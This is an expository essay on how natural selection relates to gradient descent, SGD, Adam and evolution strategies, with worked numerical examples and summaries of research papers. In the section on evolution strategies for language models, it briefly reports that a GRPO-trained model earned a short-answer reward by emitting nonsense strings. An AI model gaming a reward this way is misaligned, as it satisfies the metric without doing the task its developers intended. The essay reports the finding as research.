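Lande's equation differs from plain gradient descent when traits vary by different amounts. Suppose one trait has a variance of 1, another has a variance of 0.01, and the two vary independently. Then G = diag(1, 0.01), a matrix with these numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the slope is 0.1 for both traits, one generation changes their averages by

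Δz̄ = (1 × 0.1, 0.01 × 0.1) = (0.1, 0.001)

Gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed) would change both traits by the same amount, so its path would run at 45 degrees to the axis of the first trait. The population's path is less than one degree from that axis. A step of the same length along the gradient would raise log fitness by about 40% more than the population's step does.

When traits vary together, one of them can evolve in a harmful direction. Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5, and the slopes are 0.1 and −0.02. The second trait then changes by 0.5 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.02 = 0.03. It increases despite its negative slope because individuals with more of it also tend to have more of the first trait, which is beneficial.

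### Choosing the matrix

Engineers call a matrix that multiplies the gradient in this way a preconditioner, and they often choose one to speed up training. The matrix sets how fast the parameters move in each direction.

Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss. For the loss L = (x² + 100y²)/2, the curvature is 1 along x and 100 along y. At x = 1 and y = 1, the slopes are 1 and 100. Gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.02, or y will overshoot further at every step. At that rate, x covers less than 2% of its remaining distance per step. Newton's method divides each slope by the curvature in its direction, so it moves by −1 in both x and y and lands exactly on the minimum.

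The preconditioner in this example is diag(1, 0.01), the same matrix that made the population climb inefficiently. It helps Newton's method because it is calculated from the curvature of the loss, whereas the population's G depends on which variation happens to exist.

Another preconditioner gives the natural gradient, which the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari developed. Equal changes in a parameter can have different effects on a model's behaviour, so Amari's method measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities the model gives. The Fisher information matrix defines this measure, and its inverse is the preconditioner. If a model of a coin has one parameter p, the probability of heads, the inverse is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, where a change of 0.005 would alter the predicted number of heads by half.

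Selection between two types follows the natural gradient exactly. If a share p of a population has a gene variant, and having it counts as 1 and lacking it as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which is also the inverse of the Fisher information. If the variant raises relative fitness by s, the Price equation gives a change in its share of s × p(1 − p). This is a simple case of the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. The parallel is looser for a neural network, because the Fisher information comes from one network's predictions and not from a population of networks.

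*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) also treats Lande's equation as gradient ascent with the population's covariance as the preconditioner. It places learning algorithms on a scale by how the preconditioner depends on the gradient noise, with SGD at 0 and the natural gradient at 1. The paper suggests that a similar relation might hold in evolving populations, but it calls this only "potential" and motivates it with learning theory.

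### Frank's law

Frank combines all of these methods in what he calls the force–metric–bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance, where performance in machine learning is the loss with its sign reversed. The metric M is the preconditioner. The bias b covers systematic changes that the current slope does not cause, and ξ is random noise that averages to zero. Frank gets Mf from the first term of the Price equation and b from the second, then adds ξ to complete the law.

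| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of traits in the population | Slope of fitness across the population | Average change from parent to offspring | Chance in survival and reproduction |
| SGD | Learning rate, the same for every parameter | Gradient | None | Gradient noise |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Gradient | None | None |
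| Natural gradient | Inverse of the Fisher information | Gradient | None | None |
| Adam | Learning rate adjusted for each parameter | Gradient | Push from past gradients | Gradient noise |

Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, keeps two running averages for each parameter. The first averages the squared gradient, and Adam divides each step by its square root, so a parameter whose slope has long been 1 moves at about the same speed as one whose slope has long been 0.01. The second averages the gradient itself and provides momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of recent gradients even if the current one is zero. Frank classes this momentum as bias.

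### The step from a population to one network

The derivation of the law starts with a population, but SGD trains a single network. Frank therefore lets the population narrow until its members are almost identical. The slope of the fitted line then becomes the gradient at one point, which is what SGD uses. But the covariance matrix also shrinks, and for a single network it is zero. That would make Mf zero too, and the network's parameters would never change. Frank then replaces the covariance with a metric from another source, such as the learning rate an engineer chose or the curvature that Newton's method calculates.

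Frank acknowledges this replacement and argues that M, f, b and ξ contain everything needed to work out how the average moves, so it doesn't matter whether M came from a population. In the example of three types, a variance of 0.5 and a slope of 0.2 moved the average from 2 to 2.1. In a single network with one parameter, a learning rate of 0.5 and the same slope would also move the parameter from 2 to 2.1.

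This is correct about the average, but the population's average changed because the individuals' shares of the population changed while their values stayed the same. Training had no shares to change, and it gave the parameter itself a new value.

The Price equation separates these two kinds of change. A single network is the whole population before and after a step, so its relative fitness is 1 and the covariance is zero. The whole gradient step falls in the second term, E(wΔθ), which in biology covers changes between parent and offspring. Under a literal reading of the Price equation, then, an SGD step isn't selection. Frank's law moves the step into the covariance term by replacing the variance with the learning rate.

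Frank also proposes that SGD approaches a population method when batches are small. Gradient noise then makes the parameters wander, so over time they sample many nearby settings, much as a population would at one moment. He likewise treats Adam's path so far as a kind of population. One can average over these settings, but each has exactly one successor, so none can outreproduce another.

### Following one lineage

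Grimmer has a different complaint about Frank's law, which he calls "taxonomic rather than generative". The law sorts the parts of an algorithm into categories, but a biologist can't use it to work out which fitness landscape, form of reproduction or pattern of deaths would produce that algorithm. He objects most to the noise, because Frank adds it without deriving it from genetic drift. He also rejects the algorithm of Whitelam and colleagues as a model of evolution, because its rule for accepting mutations comes from physics.

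Grimmer's own method, Darwinian Lineage Simulations, starts with a population of individuals that reproduce asexually. Each genome is a list of continuous numbers, like the parameters of a neural network. In each generation, individuals leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, and every number in an offspring's genome gets a random mutation with variance μ². Fitness depends on the genome and the environment, but not on how common other genomes are. Grimmer treats the whole population as a smooth distribution that evolves deterministically.

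To connect this to training, he sets the logarithm of fitness equal to the negative of the loss. A language model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, so its fitness is that probability. A network that gave the right word a probability of 0.5 would leave ten times as many offspring as one that gave it 0.05. Each new batch of training examples acts as a new environment that lasts one generation.

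Because asexual lineages never mix, Grimmer can divide the population into any groups, let each evolve separately, and combine them afterwards to get exactly the population that would have evolved undivided. Fitter groups get more weight when he combines them. For example, two groups of equal size with average fitnesses of 1 and 1.5 make up 40% and 60% of the next generation.

If the genomes in a group form a narrow bell curve with covariance matrix V, then in one generation:

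1. Selection moves the group's average by V times the gradient of log fitness.
2. Mutation adds μ² to the variance in every direction.

The first is a gradient step with V as the preconditioner. The second means that the learning rate grows by itself. If a population starts as one individual, with a slope of 1 and μ² = 0.01, its average doesn't move in the first generation because there is no variance yet. It moves by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 in the next three.

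Grimmer's formulas hold only for narrow groups, so he stops this growth in variance by following just part of the group. A bell curve with variance 0.06 can be divided into many narrower ones with variance 0.05, whose centres are spread out with variance 0.01. Choosing one of them at random brings the variance back to 0.05 but also shifts the average by a random amount, and this shift is the lineage's genetic drift.

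The narrower the part he follows, the larger the typical shift. If V is the covariance matrix in one generation and V′ in the next, the drift must have the covariance matrix

W = μ²I − (V′ − V)

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for mutations of equal variance in every direction. With μ² = 0.01, a constant learning rate requires noise with variance 0.01. Lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the required variance to 0.02. Raising it to 0.06 requires no noise at all, and it can't rise faster than that because a variance can't be negative. Engineers who increase the learning rate at the start of training would have to keep to this limit.

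### Where SGD and Adam fit

SGD with this noise added follows the average genome of one lineage in such a population. The match holds only if the loss is approximately quadratic across the width of the group and the learning rate times the curvature is much less than 1. The learning rate must also be set before the gradient at the new position is known, because Grimmer chooses the shape of the groups before he picks which one to follow.

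In Grimmer's scheme, the gradient noise in ordinary SGD doesn't count towards W, because it comes from the changing environment, while drift comes from following only part of a lineage. A training run that lowers its learning rate, as most do, therefore needs extra noise to qualify as Darwinian selection.

With a constant learning rate and no mutation, the relation requires no added noise, so plain SGD seems to qualify, but only over short periods, because selection itself reduces a population's variance near a fitness peak. The reduction in one generation is small enough to leave out of the simple formula, but it accumulates. By Grimmer's fuller formula, a population with variance 0.1 near a peak with curvature 1 would lose half its variance in ten generations.

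The fuller formula also gives a version of Newton's method. For one trait near a peak, the average moves by

slope / (1/V + curvature)

On a slope of 1 with a curvature of 1, a narrow group with V = 0.1 moves by 0.09, while a group with V = 10 moves by 0.91, close to the step of 1 that Newton's method would take. Engineers already use this formula and call it damped Newton's method. The extra term 1/V prevents steps that are too long.

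A population also tends to develop the kind of preconditioner that Newton's method calculates. Suppose a fitness peak has curvatures of 1 and 100, a population starts with variance 1 in both traits, and no new mutations arise. After ten generations the variances are about 0.09 and 0.001. Their ratio is 91, close to the 100 that Newton's method would use. But both variances have shrunk, so the population moves much more slowly. Frank points out that mutation may take a while to restore variation after strong selection. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES avoids this problem by keeping its variance high.

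Adam doesn't fit Darwinian selection, even with the noise added. One problem is that it scales each step using a running average that includes the current gradient. This is easy to fix, and Grimmer does so by using the average up to the previous step. Momentum is a more serious problem because it moves the parameters even when the current slope is zero, which only drift can do in a lineage.

Grimmer replaces momentum with extra variance in the direction of past gradients. This increases the effect of a current slope in that direction, but a current slope of zero still has no effect. The change can reverse the direction of a step, though Grimmer calls it minor. Suppose a model has one parameter, its past slopes average 1, its current slope is −1, and Adam gives the past a weight of 0.9. Adam moves forwards in proportion to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. Grimmer's version moves backwards in proportion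 to 1, as it would without momentum.

With more than one parameter, the extra variance can still help. Grimmer tested his version on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-parameter problem with a narrow, curving ridge. Both his version and ordinary Adam with noise reached the peak. Gradient ascent with noise mostly wandered, because the sharp curvature across the ridge required a tiny learning rate, and the mutations overwhelmed the small gradient steps. A two-parameter test is weak evidence of how well his version would train a large network.

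### What such general results can establish

Grimmer describes SGD with the right noise as a scientifically valid simulation of Darwinian evolution. Grimmer's result is stronger than Frank's in one respect, because he specifies a population that reproduces and derives the update from it. But a training run calculates only the average genome of one lineage in that population, without creating the individuals that would differ, reproduce and die. Reconstructing the whole population would require running many simulations and weighting each by its lineage's accumulated fitness, which engineers don't do when they train a network.

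The gradient steps also depend on how Grimmer divides the population. He could follow a single individual in each generation, so that V is always zero. Every lineage would then be a random walk with no gradient step, and selection would appear only in the weight each lineage gets at the end. Combined with these weights, the random walks give exactly the same population. So the same population under selection can be described with or without lineages that move as SGD does.

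Frank writes that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis but rather a universal mathematical structure", and that at first it only divides change into parts. No experiment on a neural network could therefore refute it, and the fact that an algorithm fits it is no evidence that the algorithm works by selection. The law is useful because it shows that results about preconditioners in one field may apply in another. Frank notes a major difference between the fields, which is that natural processes set the covariance matrix in biology, whereas people choose the metric in an algorithm.

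The law also covers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Suppose someone thinks a coin's chance of heads is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the coin lands heads. Under the three hypotheses, the probability of heads was 0.8, 1 and 1.2 times the average, so the updated probabilities are 20%, 50% and 30%. These are the same numbers as for the three types of individual at the start of this section, and the Price equation describes both cases equally well, even though the hypotheses have no offspring.

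Frank's earlier work applies the Price equation even more widely. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2017), a "population" can consist of organisms, particles or anything else that can be assigned probabilities. *The Price Equation Program* (2018) extends the equation to thermodynamics and mechanics. If fitting the equation were enough to make SGD a form of natural selection, then a person's reasoning about a coin and much of physics would be forms of natural selection too.

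Grimmer uses a gradient equation for both development and evolution. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, he compares an ordinary training run to one lifetime and calls the gradient steps within it development, not evolution. Evolution happens between runs, when the network starts again with slightly different initial parameters or a different learning rule. In his model, each failure at a task during training carries a small risk of death, so lineages that learn quickly do better. A lineage's path across these lifetimes is noisy gradient ascent on log fitness, and learning within each lifetime can be gradient ascent too.

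## What a computed gradient provides that random trials do not

Random mutation and gradient descent can move a network in the same direction on average, but mutation needs far more computation to cover the same distance. The reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which of a network's parameters helped or hurt its score.

The toy network that multiplied its input by w₁ = 2 and then by w₂ = 3 gave an answer that was too high. Backpropagation found slopes of 3 for w₁ and 2 for w₂, so gradient descent would lower both. A random mutation might raise w₁ by 0.01 and lower w₂ by 0.02. The loss would change by about 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01, so selection would keep both changes, even though the first made the network worse. A mutation test measures only the combined effect of the changes, so it can't show which ones helped.

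Trial and error can find the slope of the loss for every parameter by changing one parameter at a time and measuring the loss after each change, a method called finite differences. A network with a billion parameters would need about a billion evaluations for a single step. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) estimate that doing without backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation. This suggests that backpropagation finds the same slopes with roughly as much computation as three evaluations.

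### The cost of random trials in high dimensions

Changing all the parameters at once takes less computation than finite differences, but most of each mutation does nothing to lower the loss. When the algorithm keeps only mutations that don't raise the loss, the average movement downhill is about 0.4σ per trial, however many parameters there are. The length of a mutation is about σ√N for N parameters, because the squares of the individual changes add up. Average progress is therefore about 1/√(2πN) of the mutation's length.

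This is about 0.5% for the 7,489-parameter network that Whitelam and colleagues trained, and 0.0013% for a network with a billion parameters. The percentages are small because, with so many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient.

A gradient step of the same length as a random mutation moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If both kinds of step are short enough for the slope to stay constant, one gradient step on a billion parameters lowers the loss as much as 79,000 random trials do. A gradient step takes about as much computation as three trials, so mutation needs about 26,000 times as much computation for the same reduction in loss.

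Even this comparison understates mutation's disadvantage, because moving at right angles to the gradient usually raises the loss somewhat where the loss is curved. Suppose the loss is (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²)/2, which curves equally in every direction. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. A mutation trial lowers the loss by only about 0.4/N of its current value on average, even with σ reset to its best value before every trial. With a billion parameters, halving the loss would take about 1.7 billion trials.

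Real networks can be much easier than this. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions that affect the score. Giving a simple linear model every input twice doubles its number of parameters, but random search can train it just as quickly once the engineer adjusts the mutation scale and the learning rate. In their Atari experiments, larger networks did slightly better on average than smaller ones.

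### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy gets more information from each trial by using the scores of all the mutants, including the bad ones. The version that Salimans and colleagues used at OpenAI repeats three steps:

1. Make n copies of the network, θ, and add a different random mutation σεᵢ to each. Here εᵢ is a list of numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1.
2. Run each copy and record its score, F(θ + σεᵢ). A higher score is better.
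3. Discard the copies and move the original network by the learning rate times the estimate

g = (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Each mutation contributes to the estimate in proportion to its score. Suppose there is one parameter, x = 1, the score is −x²/2, and σ is 0.1. Two copies with ε = 1 and ε = −1 have parameters of 1.1 and 0.9 and scores of −0.605 and −0.405. The estimate is (−0.605 + 0.405)/0.2 = −1, which is the true slope. Salimans and colleagues also tested mutations in mirror-image pairs like this one, because pairing makes the estimate less noisy.

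With many copies, the estimate approaches the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average of F over the bell curve of mutants. By the same reasoning as for Lande's equation, moving the centre of the curve by a tiny amount d changes this average by d times the average of Fε/σ, which is what the formula estimates.

Smoothing lets the method work on scores that have no useful slope. Suppose the score is 0 when x is negative and 1 otherwise. At x = −0.1 the slope is zero, so gradient descent would not move x. With σ = 0.1, about 16% of the mutants land above zero and score 1, and the average score over all mutants has a slope of 2.4 at that point.

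Scores like this are common in games and robot control, where engineers usually can't backpropagate through the environment. Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train networks to play 51 Atari games and compared the results with published ones for A3C, a gradient-based method. With about the same amount of computation, the evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It used about three times as many frames of play, but saved computation by skipping backpropagation. On simulated robot tasks, it needed nearly eight times as much experience as TRPO, another gradient-based method, to match TRPO's final score on one walking task, but less than a third as much on a swimming task.

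The method is also easy to split across many computers. If every machine has the random seeds that generated the mutations, they only have to exchange scores. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

### How well the estimate matches the gradient

These results surprised researchers who thought that evolutionary methods would fail with so many parameters. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the estimate's accuracy on a task where they could also calculate the true gradient. They trained a network with 3,274,634 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, testing 10,000 mutants at each step.

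The evolution strategy's gradient estimate had a correlation of only 3.9% with the true gradient, while gradients from two random batches of training examples had a correlation of 39% with each other. Yet after 2,000 steps the evolution strategy reached 96.99% accuracy, against 98.69% for SGD.

A simple rule accounts for the 3.9%. If the score changes at a constant rate over the length of a mutation, m random directions in a space of N dimensions give an estimate with a correlation of about √(m/(m + N)). The rule gives 3.9% if the 10,000 mutants were 5,000 mirror-image pairs, as in the OpenAI design. Picking only the best of 10,000 random mutants would give about 0.2%. Averaging is much better because even a mutant with a bad score provides information about which direction improves the score.

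Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to ordinary SGD until its steps had the same correlation with the true gradient as the evolution strategy's. Its accuracy was almost identical to the evolution strategy's throughout training, even in its small fluctuations. They could therefore predict how larger populations would perform without running them. They found that a correlation of 20% would give 98.99% accuracy after 40,000 steps, close to the 99.11% of SGD, but that reaching 20% took about 274,000 mutants per step, whereas SGD needs one backward pass per batch. They concluded that evolution strategies made little sense for tasks like this one, and more sense in reinforcement learning, where gradient methods also have to work with noisy estimates.

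The mutants in an evolution strategy have been called "pseudo-offspring" because none of them becomes a parent. The algorithm combines them all into one new network, whereas in nature thousands of individuals don't merge into a single descendant. An evolution strategy therefore has a population only between creating the mutants and combining them in each step.

The match with SGD depends on small mutations, and Zhang and colleagues used a σ of 0.002. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared small and larger mutations in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. In one example, the score is highest in a ring around a hole where it is zero. With σ = 0.002, the evolution strategy stopped at the edge of the hole, as gradient ascent did. With σ = 0.16, it moved to the middle of the hole, because most mutants then landed on the ring and their average score was high,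 even though the central network had the worst possible score. In another example, large mutations let the method cross a gap of zero score to reach a better region, which plain gradient ascent couldn't do.

Lehman and colleagues found a similar effect in networks of about 167,000 parameters that controlled a simulated humanoid. They compared ten networks each from an evolution strategy, TRPO and a genetic algorithm, which mutates the best networks in a population and keeps the best of the results. All scored about 6,000. They then made 1,000 random changes to each network, with the σ of 0.02 that the evolution strategy had used. Networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than the others. The genetic algorithm had trained only with mutations about a ninth of that size, because larger ones made it unstable.

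### Evolution strategies for large language models

For several years, researchers mostly used evolution strategies on networks with at most a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied one to all the parameters of seven language models, which ranged from half a billion to 8 billion parameters. They used only 30 mutants per step.

The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models. All the methods evaluated the same number of training samples. The researchers tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model, but used the same settings for the evolution strategy on all models. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved.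 The GRPO results are for groups of 30 answers.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

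These differences are large, but they come from a single kind of puzzle. In a second test, the researchers rewarded the Qwen 7B model for short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes earned the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the researchers penalised it enough for departing from the original model. When trained with the evolution strategy, it didn't do this in their runs, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that random changes to the parameters usually disrupt this behaviour, so it scores badly on average over the mutants. They present their wider explanation for the difference between the methods as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

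It is surprising that 30 mutants were enough. By the rule above, 30 random mutations of a billion parameters give an estimate whose correlation with the gradient is about 0.02%. A typical step would then move thousands of times further sideways than uphill. This can only work if most sideways movement does very little harm, which fits the researchers' suggestion that fine-tuning a language model has a low intrinsic dimension.

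The models had also already learned language through backpropagation, so fine-tuning only had to adjust abilities they mostly had. PPO and GRPO were also working from a single score for each whole answer, which gives little information about which words contributed to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that random trials could replace gradient descent in pretraining, where every word provides an exact gradient.

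A test on image classifiers also shows how much the starting point matters. In *Impacts of Darwinian Evolution on Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Du, Jiang and colleagues used differential evolution, which mutates one network by adding the difference between two others. Starting from random parameters, the method had difficulty converging. Starting from networks saved near the end of training with Adam, it raised the accuracy of a network of 11.2 million parameters from 66.12% to 66.87% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The first mutations also followed directions in which gradient-based training had already moved, because each added the difference between two saved networks.

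Other recent work reduces the computation each trial needs. Testing many mutants of a large model is slow partly because every mutant needs its own random number for every parameter. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al., 2025) presents a method called EGGROLL, which builds the mutation of each parameter matrix from much smaller matrices. In the simplest case, it multiplies a random column by a random row, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training speed for models with billions of parameters when the population of mutants is large, and results competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They also pretrained language models that calculate only with integers, where ordinary gradients are hard to use.

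*EGGROLL* mutations take less computation to produce than ordinary mutations, but they give no more information. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), even the simplest kind is nearly as sample-efficient as ordinary mutations for wide matrices. The estimates still have high variance, which the paper proposes ways to reduce.

Evolution strategies can also train on scores that combine several outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to reward agreement between a model's answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knows the answer. According to the paper, this method was chosen because standard gradient training updates the model on the error of one output at a time. That limit comes more from the usual training set-up than from gradients, since reinforcement learning could also reward a pair of answers.

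### Harmful changes that accompany helpful ones

A harmful mutation can spread through a population because it is in the same genome as a helpful one. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Suppose an asexual organism has one mutation that increases its number of offspring by 5% and another that reduces it by 2%. Its descendants inherit both and leave about 3% more offspring than the rest of the population, so both mutations spread. Sexual reproduction can separate them, because some offspring inherit one without the other.

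Something similar happens in every round of the algorithm that Whitelam and colleagues studied, because it keeps or rejects all the parameter changes together. If all 7,489 parameters of their larger network had equally steep slopes, an accepted mutation would on average move about 3,772 in the helpful direction and 3,717 in the harmful direction. The harmful changes are random, so they tend to cancel over many rounds, but any single network has many of them at any time.

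SGD moves each parameter according to its own slope. If a parameter is making the loss worse, SGD moves it back even while the rest of the network improves. Even a weak slope can outweigh the gradient noise over many steps, because the noise partly cancels while the slope adds up. If a parameter's slope is 0.001 and its noise is typically 0.1, the two have moved the parameter equally far after 10,000 steps, and after that the slope has the greater effect.

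This protection is incomplete, because each slope measures the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. In the toy network, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers w₁ to 1.7 and w₂ to 2.8, so the output falls from 6 to 4.76. Lowering w₁ alone would have given 5.1, which is closer to the target of 5. Once w₁ had moved, the change to w₂ increased the error, though the next step would begin to correct it.

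A parameter can also affect several behaviours. If raising it reduces the loss on one task by 5 and increases the loss on another by 2, SGD will raise it, and performance on the second task will get worse unless other parameters can compensate. If the second task isn't in the training data, the gradient won't reflect this harm, which is one way a network can lose an old skill while learning a new one. Under SGD, a harmful behaviour can therefore accompany a helpful one, but only when they depend on some of the same parameters.

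### Parts that training leaves in place

Natural selection has left many useless or harmful features in organisms, which may suggest that trained networks contain leftover machinery too. Genetic hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene spreads along with a helpful one nearby, is a poor argument for this, because SGD can keep a helpful part of a network without keeping a harmful part elsewhere. Better arguments for leftover machinery depend on the slopes of the loss.

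Plain SGD doesn't change a parameter whose slope is zero. Many networks contain neurons that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a neuron's total input is negative on every training example, the slopes of its incoming connections are all zero, so SGD leaves them unchanged. The neuron might still become active on an unusual input after training and affect the output in a way training never tested.

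Random mutation gradually breaks down a part that has no effect on fitness, because selection does not remove the changes. Plain SGD leaves such a part unchanged because its slope is zero, but engineers can produce a similar decline by adding weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.01% of a parameter whose slope is zero, about 37% of its value remains after 10,000 steps. Whether a useless part survives training can therefore depend on the weight decay setting, which is separate from the plain gradient.

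A harmful part, meaning one that raises the training loss, can also survive if every small change to it makes the loss worse. Removing the whole part might improve the network, but gradient descent would first have to pass through settings with a higher loss. Large random mutations can sometimes jump over such a barrier, as they did in the example with the gap. A claim that SGD leaves a harmful part in place therefore needs evidence of such a barrier, of slopes close to zero, or of parameters that the part shares with something useful. If a part lowers the loss, the gradient favours it even if the engineers would not want it.

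## How the randomness differs and which solutions it favours

The randomness in SGD comes only from the choice of training examples, whereas in the proofs about mutation it comes from the mutations. Engineers accept this randomness to save computation. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives the example of an image classifier trained for 90 passes through 1.28 million images. With batches of 256, this takes 450,000 steps. Using all the images in each of those steps would take 5,000 times as much computation. The gradient noise averages to zero for each parameter, but the noise in different parameters is often correlated because a single example can affect many parameters.

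### Two parameters that always move together

Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y. The slope of the loss is 1 for both parameters on half of the training examples and −1 for both on the other half, so the slope of the average loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of one example, every SGD step either raises both parameters by 0.1 or lowers both by 0.1. After 100 steps, each parameter has typically moved by about 1, but x − y has not changed.

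Suppose an algorithm mutates x and y with σ = 0.1 and tests each mutation on all the data. The average loss is flat, so no mutation makes it worse and the algorithm keeps them all. After 100 rounds, x and y have again each moved by about 1, but independently, so x − y has typically changed by about 1.4. Critics of the proofs use a case like this to argue that mutation and selection behave like gradient descent with added noise rather than like SGD.

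Defenders reply that natural environments vary too, so a model could test mutations on random samples of situations, much as SGD uses random batches. Whether this helps depends on how many mutations are tested on the same batch. If the strict algorithm tests one mutation per example, then on half of the examples it keeps mutations that lower x + y, and on the other half it keeps those that raise it. A mutation in any direction therefore has a 50% chance of surviving, so x and y still move independently. If the algorithm instead tries 100 mutations on the same example and keeps the best, the changes in x and y have a correlation of about 0.73. The correlation is about 0.92 with a million mutations per example, and exactly 1 in SGD.

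Grimmer has a better answer to the objection, because in his model a whole group of individuals faces each batch. If the group has a variance of 0.1 in both traits, one batch moves its average by 0.1 in both, as SGD does. Genetic drift adds independent movements in x and y, whose size follows from his noise relation. If the variance stays constant and mutations have a typical size of 0.01, the drift is a tenth as large as the movement caused by the batch.

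### Step size and splitting populations

Critics also object that SGD multiplies the slope by a fixed learning rate, while the proof that starts from reproduction gives only the direction of the average step. One defence is that practical methods such as Adam change the step size anyway. The critics answer that engineers keep inventing such methods because the differences matter. Adam can be much faster than plain SGD, and the two find networks with different properties.

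If a mutant's chance of success changes smoothly with its advantage, then for small advantages the change in that chance is proportional to the advantage, and doubling the slope doubles the average step. In the earlier map example, doubling the slope would change the chances for mutants to the north and south from 52.5% and 47.5% to 55% and 45%, doubling the average step to 0.005. So any smooth rule has a constant learning rate when mutations are small enough, but the strict algorithm doesn't, because it ignores the size of the slope.

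A more general criticism is that the average step would follow the gradient even if the method had nothing to do with evolution. When mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so any method that favours better scores must move along it on average. Tumbling carries *E. coli* towards food for much the same reason. The proofs are still correct, but this makes them weaker evidence of a special relationship between training and natural selection.

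The last dispute is whether a population would stay together. Suppose the loss is (x² − y²)/2, which curves upwards along x and downwards along y. In a population centred on zero, individuals at y = 0.1 and y = −0.1 both have lower loss than those at y = 0, so the population tends to split into two groups that move apart. A single SGD run from the same place can go only one way. Critics expect populations in a neural network's loss landscape to split like this repeatedly, until they resemble separate gradient descent runs.

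The version of the proof with sexual reproduction assumes that genes eventually mix through the whole population, so the population can't split. As its defenders say, this makes the model more like SGD, which doesn't split either, but less like natural selection, because real populations sometimes split into species. Grimmer doesn't need the assumption, because each of his lineages can evolve separately.

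### Keeping the best of many mutations

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove a correspondence that includes SGD's own kind of noise. They start from Gillespie and Orr's population-genetics model, in which a population was well adapted until its environment changed, so few of the possible mutations are improvements. Selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation spreads or dies out according to its own effect. Kucharavy and colleagues define a class of algorithms that similarly test each random change separately and keep it only if it improves the score. The class excludes evolution strategies because they combine the scores of many mutants.

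The theorem concerns a single batch. SGD takes a step of length d on that batch, while the evolutionary algorithm draws N random mutations, scores them on the same batch and keeps the best. The argument is simplest if the mutations also have length d:

1. If d is small and the gradient is not zero, the slope barely changes over the step. The improvement from a mutation then depends only on its angle to SGD's step.
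2. The best mutation is the one with the smallest angle.
3. As N grows, the smallest angle shrinks towards zero, so the best mutation converges on SGD's step.

In this limit every step matches, whereas the correspondence at finite β held only when averaged over many runs. The gradient noise also matches because both methods use the same batch, so x and y in the earlier example would move together exactly. The result has little to do with biology, though, because the gradient gives the direction of steepest improvement and a search through every direction is bound to find it.

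Such a search is impossible for a neural network. Kucharavy and colleagues give the probability that a random direction in n dimensions lies within an angle α of the gradient:

P = ½ I((n − 1)/2, ½), evaluated at sin²α

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, and α is at most 90 degrees. A random direction lies within 60 degrees of the gradient a third of the time in two dimensions and a quarter of the time in three. In 100 dimensions this happens about once in 20 million tries. For the 7,489-parameter network that Whitelam and colleagues trained, it happens about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ tries.

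### How the algorithm trained a network anyway

In a network of 9,854 parameters, the chance that a mutation lies within 60 degrees of the gradient is about one in 4 × 10⁶¹⁷. Kucharavy and colleagues nevertheless trained a network of this size to recognise handwritten digits with only 20 mutations per round, raising its accuracy from 10% to 60% in about 800 rounds.

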